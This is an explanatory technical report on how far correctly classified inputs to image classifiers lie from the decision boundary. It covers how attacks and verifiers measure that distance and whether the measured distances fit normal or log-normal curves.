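# The distribution of minimum adversarial perturbation distances

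## What is the distance to the decision boundary, and why study its distribution?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, for example a scanned digit to one of the numerals 0 to 9. An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to an input that changes the classifier's output. For an input that the classifier gets right, the distance to the decision boundary is the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier get it wrong. For some images that change is too faint for a person to see, and for others it is many times larger. This report covers how the distance varies across a set of inputs.

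The variation in distance matters because it determines the error rate under attack. If 30% of the inputs a classifier gets right lie within 0.1 of the boundary, an attacker who can change inputs by up to 0.1 can make the classifier wrong on those inputs, but not on the other 70% it gets right. The distances also affect the error rate under random noise, though less directly.

Most of the direct measurements come from small image classifiers, in papers from 2015 to 2020 and in work at Leiden and Aachen published in 2024 and 2025. The classifiers are small mainly because the measurements take a lot of computation. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) note that the programs that prove a network safe around a given input do not scale to state-of-the-art networks. MNIST (small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10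 (small colour photographs in ten classes) are the two image datasets that recur throughout.

### Scores and boundaries

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, so it is a point x in 784-dimensional space. The classifier computes a raw score for each class (called a logit in neural networks) and outputs the class with the highest score. The scores change as x moves through the space, and the decision boundary is the set of points where the two highest scores tie. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, write the boundary between classes i and j as the set of points where the scores of those two classes are equal.

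The logit gap is the difference between the highest and second-highest scores. Like the distance to the decision boundary, it shrinks to zero at the boundary. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) distinguishes the gap, which is a difference between outputs, from the distance, which is a length in input space. Multiplying every score by ten makes the gap ten times larger but doesn't move the boundary, so the distance stays the same.

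### Distance as a minimum, and the choice of norm

Write δ for a change to the input and ‖δ‖ for its size. The distance is then

r(x) = the minimum of ‖δ‖ over all δ for which the output at x + δ differs from the output at x.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), an early method for estimating r(x), uses this definition. Fawzi and colleagues also count a perturbation that lands exactly on the boundary as a change of output.

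The definition also needs a measure of size. The two most common are the l2 and l∞ ("l-infinity") norms. The l2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. Brightening all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.1 gives a perturbation of size 0.1 in l∞ and 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 in l2. Turning one black pixel white gives a perturbation of size 1 in both norms.

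Distances in different norms are not comparable, and no fixed factor converts one to another. An input's l2 distance is at least its l∞ distance and at most √d times as large, where d is the number of pixel values. The ratio can therefore be between 1 and 28 for MNIST, and between 1 and about 55 for CIFAR-10. The shape of the distribution can also depend on the norm. In *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) placed points around a parabola, each at l2 distance 1 from it. The distribution of l2 distances is a single spike, while the l∞ distances of the same points vary.

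The problem also occurs in trained networks. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) examined what was then the most successful defence, a network trained to withstand l∞ perturbations. Perturbations as small in l2 distance as those that fooled undefended networks also fooled this one.

A distance that is reasonable to require on one dataset may also be unreasonable on another. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, measured the l∞ distance between the closest two images with different correct labels. It was 0.88 in MNIST and only 0.07 in a set of German traffic signs. It is reasonable to expect a digit classifier to withstand l∞ changes of 0.3, but no traffic sign classifier can do so on every image, because a change of that size can turn some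 signs into pictures of other signs.

### The linear case

For one kind of classifier the distance has an exact formula. Take two classes and a single score w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and b a constant; the output is one class when the score is positive and the other when it is negative. The boundary is a straight line in two dimensions and a flat plane in more. In the l2 norm,

r(x) = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖,

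where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The reason is short. A change δ moves the score by w·δ, and among all changes of a given length, the one pointing straight along w or straight against it moves the score furthest, by ‖w‖ per unit of length. To bring the score to zero the change must therefore have length |w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

For a linear classifier with weights w = (3, 4) and bias b = −10, the input x = (4, 2) has a score of 12 + 8 − 10 = 10. The length of w is 5, so the Euclidean distance to the decision boundary is 10/5 = 2. The smallest change is (−1.2, −1.6), which moves x to (2.8, 0.4), where the score is 8.4 + 1.6 − 10 = 0. Doubling w and b would double the score to 20 but leave the distance at 2. For the l∞ norm, Göpfert and colleagues divide the score by the sum of the absolute weights instead. That sum is 7, so the distance is 10/7, or about 1.43. Lowering both coordinates by that much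 puts the point on the boundary. With a linear classifier, the ratio between the two distances is the same for every input, so changing the norm only rescales the distribution.

With more than two classes, there is one such distance for each rival class, and r(x) is the smallest of them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compute each distance by dividing the difference in scores by the length of the difference in weights. The rival with the second-highest score may therefore not have the nearest boundary. For example, if its score is 2 below the top score and the weight difference has length 1, its boundary is 2 away. A third class whose score is 3 below the top, with a weight difference of length 6, has a boundary only 0.5 away.

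The formula is still used, and *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) derives a bound on robustness from it. But the boundary of a deep network bends, and Wu and Yu (2019) point out in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness* that computing the exact distance to it is NP-hard. In practice, an attack gives an upper bound on the distance by finding a perturbation that changes the prediction, and a verifier gives a lower bound by proving that no perturbation within some radius does.

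### From distances to error rates

The distances r(x) measured for many correctly classified inputs form a distribution. Let F(ε) be the share of those inputs with distance at most ε, where the budget ε is the largest perturbation size an attacker may use. The density f is the derivative of F, and a histogram of the distances approximates f.

An attacker with budget ε succeeds on a correctly classified input exactly when its distance is at most ε. Robust accuracy among initially correct inputs is therefore 1 − F(ε). To get a rate over all inputs, multiply by the clean accuracy, the share that the classifier gets right with no attacker present. The added adversarial error, meaning the rise in the error rate that the attacker causes, is

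clean accuracy × F(ε).

With a clean accuracy of 95% and F(ε) = 20%, the attacker adds 19 percentage points to the 5% clean error, for a total of 24%. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) split the error under attack in this way in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They call the added error "boundary error" and define it as the share of all inputs that are correctly classified but within ε of the boundary. When ε is small, only the lower tail of the distribution, near zero, contributes to it.

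Misclassified inputs need separate treatment because their output is already wrong, so an attacker gains nothing by perturbing them. They still lie at some distance from the boundary, and papers differ in how they treat that distance. Bosman and colleagues leave these inputs out. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, define the distance as the smallest change that produces a wrong output, which is zero when the output is wrong from the start. Wu and Yu give the distance a negative sign. *DeepFool* defines it as the smallest change that alters the output, so a misclassified input gets an ordinary positive distance. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) also defines distance by a change of output, and mentions the advantage that this doesn't require knowing the correct labels.

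In an invented example, a classifier gets two of ten inputs wrong. The misclassified inputs are at distances 0.1 and 0.3 from the decision boundary, and the eight correctly classified ones are at 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. The perturbation budget is 0.15.

| Treatment of the misclassified inputs | What the histogram looks like | Share of values from 0 to 0.15 | What that share measures |
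|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | Eight positive values | 1 of 8 (12.5%) | F(ε) |
| Set to zero | A spike at zero holding 20% of the inputs | 3 of 10 (30%) | Total error under attack |
| Negative sign | Two values to the left of zero | 1 of 10 (10%) | Added adversarial error |
| Ordinary positive distance | Ten positive values, with the errors mixed in | 2 of 10 (20%) | Share of inputs whose output an attacker can change |

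The same classifier and the same budget give four different percentages. Including the misclassified inputs also creates a spike at zero, so no smooth curve can describe the whole histogram, and it inflates the region near zero, which matters most for small budgets.

The signed distance, positive for correct inputs and negative for misclassified ones, keeps the most information. If g is the density of this distance over all inputs, the area under g to the left of zero is the clean error, the area between 0 and ε is the added adversarial error, and to the right of zero g is f multiplied by the clean accuracy. *Playing it Safe* (2019) plots separate densities of this kind for ordinary and attacked inputs to a CIFAR-10 classifier. Wu and Yu's description of a negative distance as the change needed to correct the prediction holds for two classes, but with ten the nearest boundary may lead from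 one wrong class to another.

### Why one number is not enough

Papers have usually reduced the distribution to a single number. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divided each input's distance by the input's norm, then averaged the results. Later work mostly reported robust accuracy at one chosen budget. Risse and colleagues counted 22 papers on adversarial robustness at three machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020, and 12 of them gave results for only one budget.

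Two MNIST networks measured by Bosman and colleagues, "net" and "relu_4_1024", show what such a figure can leave out. For each of the first 100 training images that a network classified correctly, a verifier searched for the largest l∞ radius that it could prove safe, which the verification literature calls the critical epsilon. The search used steps of 0.002, so the recorded values are slightly below the true distances.

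| | net | relu_4_1024 |
|---|---|---|
| Images classified correctly, of 100 | 99 | 93 |
| Smallest recorded distance | 0.013 | 0.005 |
| Mean recorded distance | 0.042 | 0.073 |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.012 | 100% | 93% |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.04 | 49% | 66% |

The network "net" is safer than "relu_4_1024" at a budget of 0.012 (about three of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file) but clearly less safe at 0.04 (about ten steps), so their F curves cross. The distances for "net" bunch together, with none very small but half below 0.04, while those for "relu_4_1024" spread widely, with a few very vulnerable images and many robust ones. The robust accuracies leave out misclassified images, but the reversal remains when those are counted as errors. Using the formula above and the image counts in the table, total error is roughly 1% for "net" and 14% for "relu_4_1024" at the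 smaller budget, and 51% and 39% at the larger. This conversion is not in the paper, and the lead of "net" at 0.012 rests on only six or seven images.

Such reversals occur in other networks too. Risse and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers that other researchers had trained with four methods meant to improve robustness. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked inputs, had the lowest error of the four at an l∞ budget of 1/255 (38%) and the highest at 8/255 (92%). They also proved that no finite list of budgets is a safe substitute for the curve. For any two finite lists with no budget in common, there exist a data distribution and two classifiers such that one classifier has lower error than the other at every budget on the first list and higher error at every budget on the second.

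A single budget also lets developers optimize for that budget alone. Risse and colleagues examined networks trained to withstand one budget on MNIST and on a similar dataset of clothing images, and saw the slope of the error curve change at about that budget. They read this as a possible sign of overfitting, since a network can score well even if training moves the boundary only just past the chosen distance.

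Averages fail in a different way, by hiding what happens to the images closest to the boundary. Wu and Yu trained a linear classifier to tell the zeros of MNIST from the ones and tracked the distances to its decision boundary during training. The smallest distance kept growing while the average kept falling, even after the classifier had stopped making errors on the training images. Someone tracking only the average would have concluded that the classifier was becoming less robust, the opposite of what the minimum suggested. The histogram showed that most of the images were moving towards the boundary while the closest ones moved away from it.

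## How is the distance measured for one input?

Finding r(x) for one image means searching hundreds or thousands of dimensions for the nearest point with a different output. This is usually infeasible to do exactly for a deep network, so researchers use upper bounds from attacks and lower bounds from verifiers. A histogram of attack results is therefore shifted to the right of the true distribution, and a histogram of proven radii is shifted to the left.

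### Line search and DeepFool

The attack that needs the least computation moves the input along a single direction, usually chosen using the loss, a number that measures how wrong the classifier's output is. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient of the loss, which points in the direction where the loss rises fastest. A line search along that direction then narrows down the shortest step that changes the output. In the l∞ version, the fast gradient sign method, every pixel moves by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.

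Searching in a straight line along the gradient at the starting image finds the exact distance for a two-class linear classifier. If the boundary is curved, the gradient may point well away from the nearest boundary point, and the line may miss the boundary altogether. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that on some datasets even very large steps left some images correctly classified.

DeepFool, their own method, recomputes the direction as it goes. At each step it replaces the score function f with the flat plane that touches it at the current point, and jumps to where that plane reaches zero. For two classes the update is

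xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ − f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ) / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²,

where ∇f is the gradient of the score. This is the linear distance formula applied again and again, and it stops when the output changes. With more classes, DeepFool computes the linear distance to each rival class at every step and jumps towards the nearest. The steps often converge to a point exactly on the boundary, so the method finally lengthens the whole perturbation by 2% to push it across.

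An invented example shows how both methods can miss the minimum. The input has two values, a and b, and the score is ab − 1. At the starting point (4, 2), the score is 7 and its gradient is (2, 4). A line search along the gradient meets the boundary at (3.16, 0.32), a distance of 1.88. DeepFool's first step is −(7/20) × (2, 4) = (−0.7, −1.4), which leads to (3.3, 0.6), where the score is still 0.98. The gradient there is (0.6, 3.3), so the next step mostly lowers b. DeepFool ends at (3.25, 0.31), a distance of 1.85 before the 2% is added. The nearest boundary point is (3.88, 0.26), only 1.75 away, but DeepFool misses it because it never reverses the first step's change to a. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the method greedy and give no guarantee that it finds the smallest perturbation.

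In their tests it still found much smaller perturbations than the fast gradient sign method. The average perturbation, as a fraction of the image's norm, was 0.20 against 1.0 on an MNIST network, and 0.0019 against 0.047 on GoogLeNet, a network for the ImageNet photographs. Part of that gap arises because the fast gradient method used one step length for the whole dataset, the shortest that fooled 90% of the images, instead of a separate line search for each image.

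### Minimum-norm attacks

DeepFool stops once it has crossed the boundary. Most later minimum-norm attacks then search for a smaller perturbation that also crosses it. They minimise ‖δ‖ on the condition that the output at x + δ is wrong and that x + δ is a valid image. Ordinary gradient descent can't handle the first condition, because the output switches abruptly and provides no useful gradient.

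Attacks estimate this distance in several ways. The Carlini–Wagner attack of 2017 minimizes the size of the perturbation plus a penalty for a correct output, and searches for the right weight between the two. Other attacks shrink the search radius after each success and expand it after each failure. An attack designed for a fixed budget can also be used if it is run repeatedly at different budgets. In *AttackBench* (2024), Cinà, Rony and colleagues doubled or halved the budget until they had one success and one failure, then bisected the interval between them.

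An attack has to suit the norm used to measure the distance. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) ran Carlini–Wagner and a repeated version of the fast gradient sign method on the same CIFAR-10 network. The average l2 distance was 0.195 with Carlini–Wagner and 0.721 with the repeated fast gradient sign method. In l∞, Carlini–Wagner gave the larger average, 0.023 compared with 0.018.

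### How far do attacks differ?

*AttackBench* is the broadest comparison of attacks. It covers 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks and a selection of them on four ImageNet networks, with at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For each image, Cinà and colleagues took the smallest distance found by any attack as the best known value. They plotted robust accuracy against perturbation budget for each attack and for the best known values, and scored each attack by comparing the areas under the two curves. A score of 100% means the attack matched the best known distance on every image.

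The l2 scores on CIFAR-10 vary enormously. DDN, the top-ranked attack in that norm, is one of those that adjust a radius.

| Attack (l2, CIFAR-10) | Undefended network | Network with obfuscated gradients | Average over five networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | 98% | 83% | 93% |
| DeepFool (Foolbox version) | 67% | 1% | 41% |
| Fast gradient method with a search over budgets | 46% | 39% | 38% |

The network in the middle column has a defence that makes its gradients uninformative. DeepFool still changed that network's output on every image, but with perturbations far larger than necessary. This matters for older work because a DeepFool histogram for such a network would show almost no images near the boundary even if there were many.

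The result also depends on the implementation. An attack called APGD scored 91% under the l1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes, in its original implementation and about 26% in another library. The library's version restarted five times by default instead of once, and ran out of passes before trying the smaller budgets.

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, the successor to *AttackBench*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (July 2026) combined several minimum-norm attacks and kept the smallest distance for each image. They chose the combination on 17 defended networks, from a pool that did not include DeepFool, and tested it on 13 others. With 12,000 passes per image, it scored 98.4% to 99.95% in l2 and 99.1% to 99.9% in l∞ on those 13. AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks, scored 93.7% to 99.99% in l2. AutoAttack reports only robust accuracy at a chosen budget, so Scionis and colleagues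 ran it at ten budgets per network and drew straight lines between the results.

These scores make the distances look more accurate than they are. Under the definition in *Adversarial Frontiers*, an attack's average excess distance equals its shortfall from 100% multiplied by the difference between the largest and the average best known distance. If the most robust image is five times as far from the boundary as the average one, a score of 98% means the average distance is about 8% too high (0.02 × 4). The paper does not give this conversion. The best known distances are only the smallest in the pool, so the true minimum may be smaller.

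### Complete verifiers and binary search

A complete verifier takes an image and a radius ε and, given enough time, either proves that no change within ε switches the output or produces one that does. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive values on unchanged and turn negative values into zero. Fixing which units are on and which are off makes the network linear and easy to analyse, but the number of on–off combinations grows exponentially with the number of units. Branch-and-bound verifiers split the problem into ever smaller cases and discard each case they can prove safe.

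The verifier checks whether a single radius is safe, so finding the distance takes several checks. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, started with an l∞ interval from 0 to 0.256 and tested the midpoint. A safe midpoint became the new lower end, and an unsafe one became the new upper end. They stopped when the interval was about 0.001 wide and recorded the lower end. Each check took 11 seconds on average for a network of only 100 neurons, so the eight or nine checks take about a minute and a half per image.

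Bosman and colleagues needed a more elaborate search because their verifier often ran out of time or memory. They used a fixed grid of 200 radii, from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002, and a method called k-binary search, which checks k radii at once. With k = 2, the two radii divide the remaining range into thirds, so the first checks are at about 0.13 and 0.27. If the verifier proves 0.27 safe, then 0.13 is also safe and its check can stop early. If the verifier finds an adversarial example at 0.13, the check at 0.27 is unnecessary.

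The verifier had one hour of processor time for each question. When it could not classify every radius between the largest proven safe and the smallest proven unsafe, Bosman and colleagues recorded the largest proven safe. For example, if 0.003 is safe, 0.005 times out and 0.007 is unsafe, the recorded distance is 0.003, although the true distance could be almost 0.007. This happened for 61 of 2,301 combinations of network and image. For the rest, the true distance is within one grid step of the recorded distance.

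All the values of k that they tried gave the same distances at different costs:

| Questions at once | Average questions per image | Processor time per image | Elapsed time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.7 | 2.8 hours | 2.7 hours |
| 2 | 11.8 | 3.5 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 8 | 28.5 | 7.6 hours | 1.2 hours |

The main measurements used k = 2. At 3.5 hours each, 2,301 distances take about 340 days of processor time, a total calculated here and not given in the paper. All of these distances were for twelve fully connected networks that classify 28 × 28 pixel images of digits.

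Complete verification has no single maximum network size, because the computation required also depends on how the network is built and trained. In 2018, Weng, Zhang and colleagues wrote in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that verifying one input to a network of a few hundred neurons could take a few hours. Liu and colleagues could not get exact distances for a small convolutional MNIST network after several days of computation. By 2025, Bosman and colleagues could measure distances for their twelve MNIST networks with few gaps, and for larger ones they used α,β-CROWN, which won the annual verification competition in 2021, 2022 and 2023. Complete verification still required too much computation to give dependable distributions for their convolutional CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign networks.

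### Incomplete verifiers

An incomplete verifier is faster than a complete one but cannot always determine whether an image is safe. It typically computes, layer by layer, a range of possible values for each neuron when the input may vary by up to ε. The ranges are wider than necessary because the method does not fully account for how values depend on each other. For example, if a value v lies between −1 and 1, simple interval arithmetic puts v − v between −2 and 2, although it is always zero. If the correct class has the highest score throughout these ranges, the image is provably safe. Otherwise the verifier returns "unknown".

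A binary search treats "unknown" as unsafe, so its result is a valid lower bound that may be below the true distance. Liu and colleagues compared complete and incomplete verifiers on their 100-neuron network. The incomplete verifier took less than a second per query, and its nonzero radii were between 44% and 100% of the exact ones. A radius of zero means that the verifier could not prove the input safe even at the smallest radius the search tried. For their convolutional networks, they had radii only from the incomplete verifier, so they could not tell how far these were below the exact values.

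### CLEVER

CLEVER, which Weng and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, estimates a lower bound on the distance without a verifier. Let g be the predicted class's score minus the score of another class. The lower bound on the distance to the boundary between them is g(x)/L, where L is the steepest slope of g in a ball around x. For example, if g(x) = 6 and g can't fall by more than 3 per unit of distance, the boundary must be at least 2 away. For l2 distances the slope is the length of the gradient, and for l∞ distances it is the sum of the gradient's absolute values.

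Finding L is the hard part. CLEVER samples random points in the ball, computes the slope at each one and keeps the largest value from each batch. Weng and colleagues used 500 batches of 1,024 points. Even the largest of these slopes is probably below the true maximum, so they used extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate L. They fitted a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper endpoint, to the batch maxima and took that endpoint as the estimate. The score for each rival is the smaller of g(x)/L and the radius of the ball, and the final score is the smallest across rivals.

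The method works on large networks, and a 2026 review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, still lists it as a way to estimate slopes. But its output is an estimate and can be too high or too low. A true lower bound can never be higher than the distance at which an attack succeeds. On the ImageNet network Inception-v3, however, the score was higher than the l2 distance found by the Carlini–Wagner attack for 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class. For two other ImageNet networks, this happened on at most 4% of images.

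Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, constructed a case where CLEVER fails completely. Suppose a network first rounds each pixel to one of 255 levels. This barely affects its outputs or its vulnerability, but it makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, because a slight change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same. CLEVER then samples only zero gradients and rates the network as extremely robust. The theory behind CLEVER excludes functions with jumps, so Goodfellow also replaced each jump with a steep ramp, which can be made so narrow that random samples almost never land on it. Rounding in computer arithmetic can accidentally have the same effect, and CLEVER's output doesn't show when this has happened.

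*On Extensions of CLEVER*, a reply from the method's developers, argues that the person evaluating a network knows about such a layer and can compute gradients as if it weren't there. When gradients were computed this way on an ImageNet network, the average score for the most likely wrong class fell from 0.142 to 0.102 with coarse rounding and 0.115 with JPEG compression, so the masking layers no longer raised it. This doesn't help with masking that nobody has noticed, and the score is still an estimate rather than a guarantee.

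### What the errors do near zero

Let F(ε) be the share of images that have an adversarial example within distance ε. It is at least the share that an attack fools within that budget and at most the share that a verifier fails to prove safe. An estimate of F(ε) from CLEVER scores can be too high or too low.

The invented example below shows how much this matters for small distances. In it, the attack overestimates every distance by 20%, the complete verifier uses the grid of Bosman and colleagues, and the incomplete verifier proves robustness up to half of the true radius.

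| | True distance | Attack | Complete verifier on a grid | Incomplete verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.0008 | 0.0010 | below the grid | 0.0004 |
| Image 2 | 0.0024 | 0.0029 | 0.001 | 0.0012 |
| Image 3 | 0.0044 | 0.0053 | 0.003 | 0.0022 |
| Image 4 | 0.0062 | 0.0074 | 0.005 | 0.0031 |
| Image 5 | 0.0096 | 0.0115 | 0.009 | 0.0048 |
| Number at or below 0.005 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

With many images and a density that is roughly flat near zero, a 20% overestimate leaves about 17% too few images within a small budget ε, because only those truly within ε/1.2 appear there. Radii at 44% of their true size, the worst case in Liu and colleagues' comparison, would put about 2.3 times the correct number there. Real errors vary from image to image, so they can also change the shape of the distribution, which a constant percentage error would preserve. An attack that fails badly on a few of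 the images closest to the boundary removes them from the lower tail. An incomplete verifier that proves nothing for some images creates a spike at zero, which looks like a group of images right on the boundary.

Time-outs also lower the recorded distances. A time-out rate of 2.6% has a negligible effect on the average, but it affects two or three images in a hundred, and the lower tail may contain only five or six. If time-outs leave those two or three images with very small recorded distances, the images can make up half of the tail.

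The grid rounds every distance down by up to 0.002. For a distance of 0.1 that is at most 2%, but a distance of 0.0049 becomes 0.003, almost 40% too low. This relative error matters for curves fitted to the logarithm of the distance, such as the log-normal. Rounding causes no error at the grid points, as long as the reader counts a recorded value as safe. For example, image 4 in the table is at 0.005 because the verifier proved it safe there. The histogram has no information between grid points, and below 0.001 the grid can't distinguish an image almost on the boundary from one at 0.0009.

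Attacks with a fixed list of budgets can leave a wider gap. Weng and colleagues ran a repeated fast gradient sign attack whose smallest budget was 0.01. When the target was the most likely wrong class, the attack's average l∞ distance on the ImageNet network MobileNet was 0.010, while the Carlini–Wagner attack averaged 0.006 on the same images. Most of the first attack's distances were probably at its smallest budget, so a histogram would show a spike at 0.01 and almost nothing below it.

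## What shapes have been fitted to the measured distances?

Two groups have tested whether verified distances follow a standard statistical distribution, and their results conflict. Liu and colleagues reported in 2020 that the distances follow a normal distribution in most of their networks. In 2025, Bosman and colleagues found that a log-normal distribution described 11 of their 12 MNIST networks, and wrote that this contradicts the earlier result. Lyu and colleagues had already used a normal fit in 2015.

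The normal distribution is the symmetric bell curve. About two-thirds of its values lie within one standard deviation of the mean, and the curve extends below zero, although distances cannot be negative. A quantity is log-normal if its logarithm is normal. Log-normal values are always positive, and their curve rises steeply on the left and has a long tail on the right. The range that holds the middle two-thirds or so of the values is found by dividing and multiplying the median by the same factor, instead of subtracting and adding the same amount. For example, if the median distance is 0.06 and the natural logarithms of the distances have a standard deviation of 0.5, the factor is about 1.65, so about two-thirds of the distances lie between 0.036 and 0.099.

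The choice between a normal and a log-normal curve matters most near zero. Bosman and colleagues measured a mean distance of 0.071 and a standard deviation of 0.035 for one network, "net_256x6". The shares below, which are not in the paper, come from normal and log-normal curves with that mean and standard deviation.

| Share of distances | Normal | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | 2.1% | 0 |
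| Below 0.01 | 4.1% | 0.004% |
| Below 0.02 | 7.3% | 0.65% |
| Below 0.05 | 27% | 30% |
| Below 0.10 | 80% | 83% |

The normal and log-normal curves give almost the same error rate at a budget of 0.05 or 0.10, but very different rates at 0.01. Even excluding negative distances, which are impossible, the normal curve puts about 2% of the images within 0.01 of the boundary, more than 500 times the log-normal share.

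### The evidence for a normal distribution

Liu and colleagues wanted to detect adversarial inputs by their distance from the boundary. They had found that correctly classified inputs usually lie much further away than adversarial ones, so a detector could reject any input that is too close. An attacker who knew about the detector might look for adversarial inputs with large distances. If the distances of ordinary inputs also followed a known distribution, the attacker would have to imitate that distribution too, which is harder.

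The histogram for one small network looked like a normal distribution, so Liu and colleagues ran a formal test of normality on 34 networks, 31 for MNIST and three for CIFAR-10. The networks were fully connected or convolutional, with ReLU, sigmoid or tanh units. For each network, the researchers used an incomplete verifier to compute lower bounds on the distances for the first 100 correctly classified test images.

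They used D'Agostino and Pearson's test, which checks two features of a sample. Skewness measures how lopsided the sample is, and is zero for a normal distribution. Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails are. The test converts each into a score, Z₁ for skewness and Z₂ for kurtosis, that would itself be roughly standard normal if the data were normal. It then computes

K² = Z₁² + Z₂²

and turns K² into a p-value, the probability of a K² at least this large if the data really are normal. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the test rejects normality when K² is above about 6. The threshold also means that about one truly normal sample in 20 fails by chance.

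Liu and colleagues state that, at a threshold of 0.05, 25 networks follow a normal distribution and nine do not. But their table lists at least 12 p-values below 0.05, so at most 22 networks passed. The count of nine looks like a mistake. It matches the number of p-values below 0.01, but they also treat a network with a p-value of 0.033 as a failure. If all 34 distributions were normal, fewer than two should fail on average at the 0.05 threshold.

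All five networks with three layers of 30 neurons failed, including three copies of the same ReLU design. Three copies of one convolutional design all passed, with p-values between 0.49 and 0.83. Liu and colleagues could not explain the difference, but suggested that medium-sized networks with high accuracy usually pass. The most accurate of the 34 networks, at 99.1%, failed with a p-value of 0.001.

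The lower bounds could also have distorted the shape, since the incomplete verifier underestimates some distances more than others. But for the one network where Liu and colleagues also had exact distances, both the exact distances and the lower bounds failed the test, even though the histograms looked normal.

Passing this test does give some information. With 100 images and ordinary tails, a sample passes if its skewness is between about −0.6 and 0.6. A log-normal distribution as wide as the one for net_256x6 has a skewness of about 1.6, so samples from it would almost always fail. The distances in the networks that passed were therefore either not log-normal or much less spread out, with a standard deviation of roughly a fifth of the mean or less. (These figures are calculations from the test's formula, not results from the paper.)

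But a sample can have ordinary skewness and kurtosis without resembling a bell curve. The tanh network for CIFAR-10 passed with a p-value of 0.39, although its average distance over ten images was only 0.0008. If the search had the same tolerance of 0.001 as for the exact distances, most of the 100 values were probably within two steps of zero, and so few distinct values can't establish a smooth shape.

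### The evidence for a log-normal distribution

Bosman and colleagues measured fewer networks but more accurately, using a complete verifier to find near-exact distances for up to 100 training and 100 test images per network. None of the 12 networks was adversarially trained. They tested each distribution against a log-normal curve with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, and only "net_256x4" failed.

The disagreement with Liu and colleagues is smaller than it looks. Only eight of their 34 networks were of the same type as Bosman and colleagues' 12, fully connected MNIST networks with ReLU units, and four of those eight failed the normality test. So the earlier results don't favour a normal distribution for this type of network either. Most of the networks that passed the test were of types that Bosman and colleagues did not study.

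The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the measured cumulative curve F(ε), a staircase that rises by 1/n at each of the n distances, with the cumulative curve of the proposed distribution. It takes the largest vertical gap between them and multiplies it by √n. At the 5% level, the test rejects the proposed distribution if the result is above about 1.36, which for 100 images means a gap above about 0.136.

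Suppose a log-normal curve puts 40% of distances below 0.06, but 50 of 100 measured distances are below 0.06. If this gap of 0.10 is the largest between the curve and the data, the test statistic is 0.10 × √100 = 1.0, and the test does not reject the curve. With 400 images and the same gap, the statistic is 0.10 × √400 = 2.0, and the test rejects the curve.

Failing to reject a curve therefore means only that the sample was not far enough from the curve to rule it out, and other curves may fit equally well. Bosman and colleagues describe their result as support for the log-normal hypothesis, but they report no matching test of a normal curve. Neither paper tested other distributions for positive quantities, such as the gamma or the Weibull.

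### How much the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can detect

Bosman and colleagues give both the mean and the standard deviation of the distances for five of their networks, which is enough to compare the normal and log-normal curves directly. The largest vertical gap between the two curves, which the paper does not calculate, is between 0.08 and 0.13 for each network. These gaps are all below 0.136, the standard test's rejection threshold for 100 images, so the test would often accept both curves for the same network.

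The threshold of 0.136 also assumes that the researchers chose the curve before seeing the data. If they estimate its mean and standard deviation from the same sample, the gap tends to be smaller because the curve has been fitted to that data. The Lilliefors correction accounts for this and lowers the 5% threshold for 100 images to about 0.089. A gap of 0.11 would pass the standard test, even though fewer than one in a hundred log-normal samples would produce a gap that large after fitting.

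Bosman and colleagues do not state where the parameters of the tested curves came from, and they don't mention a correction. But an appendix plots log-normal curves fitted to the same 100 images, so the tests probably used those fits. If so, some of the 11 networks might fail with the corrected threshold. We can't tell how many because the paper does not give the gaps.

The test is weakest in the lower tail. Both cumulative curves start at zero, so the gap between them is small there even when one fit predicts hundreds of times as many images as the other. In the table above, the normal and log-normal shares below 0.01 differ by a factor of about 1,000, but the gap is only 0.04.

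For example, the lowest recorded distance for net_256x6 was 0.001, both for the 97 training images and for the 98 test images. With a grid step of 0.002, the true distance of such an image should be below 0.003, unless a time-out cut the search short. Under the log-normal curve in the table, fewer than one image in ten billion would be that close to the boundary. A curve fitted to the logarithms would be wider, so such images would be less improbable but still very rare. The log-normal curve still passed the test because one image among 97 changes the height of the measured curve by only about 0.01.

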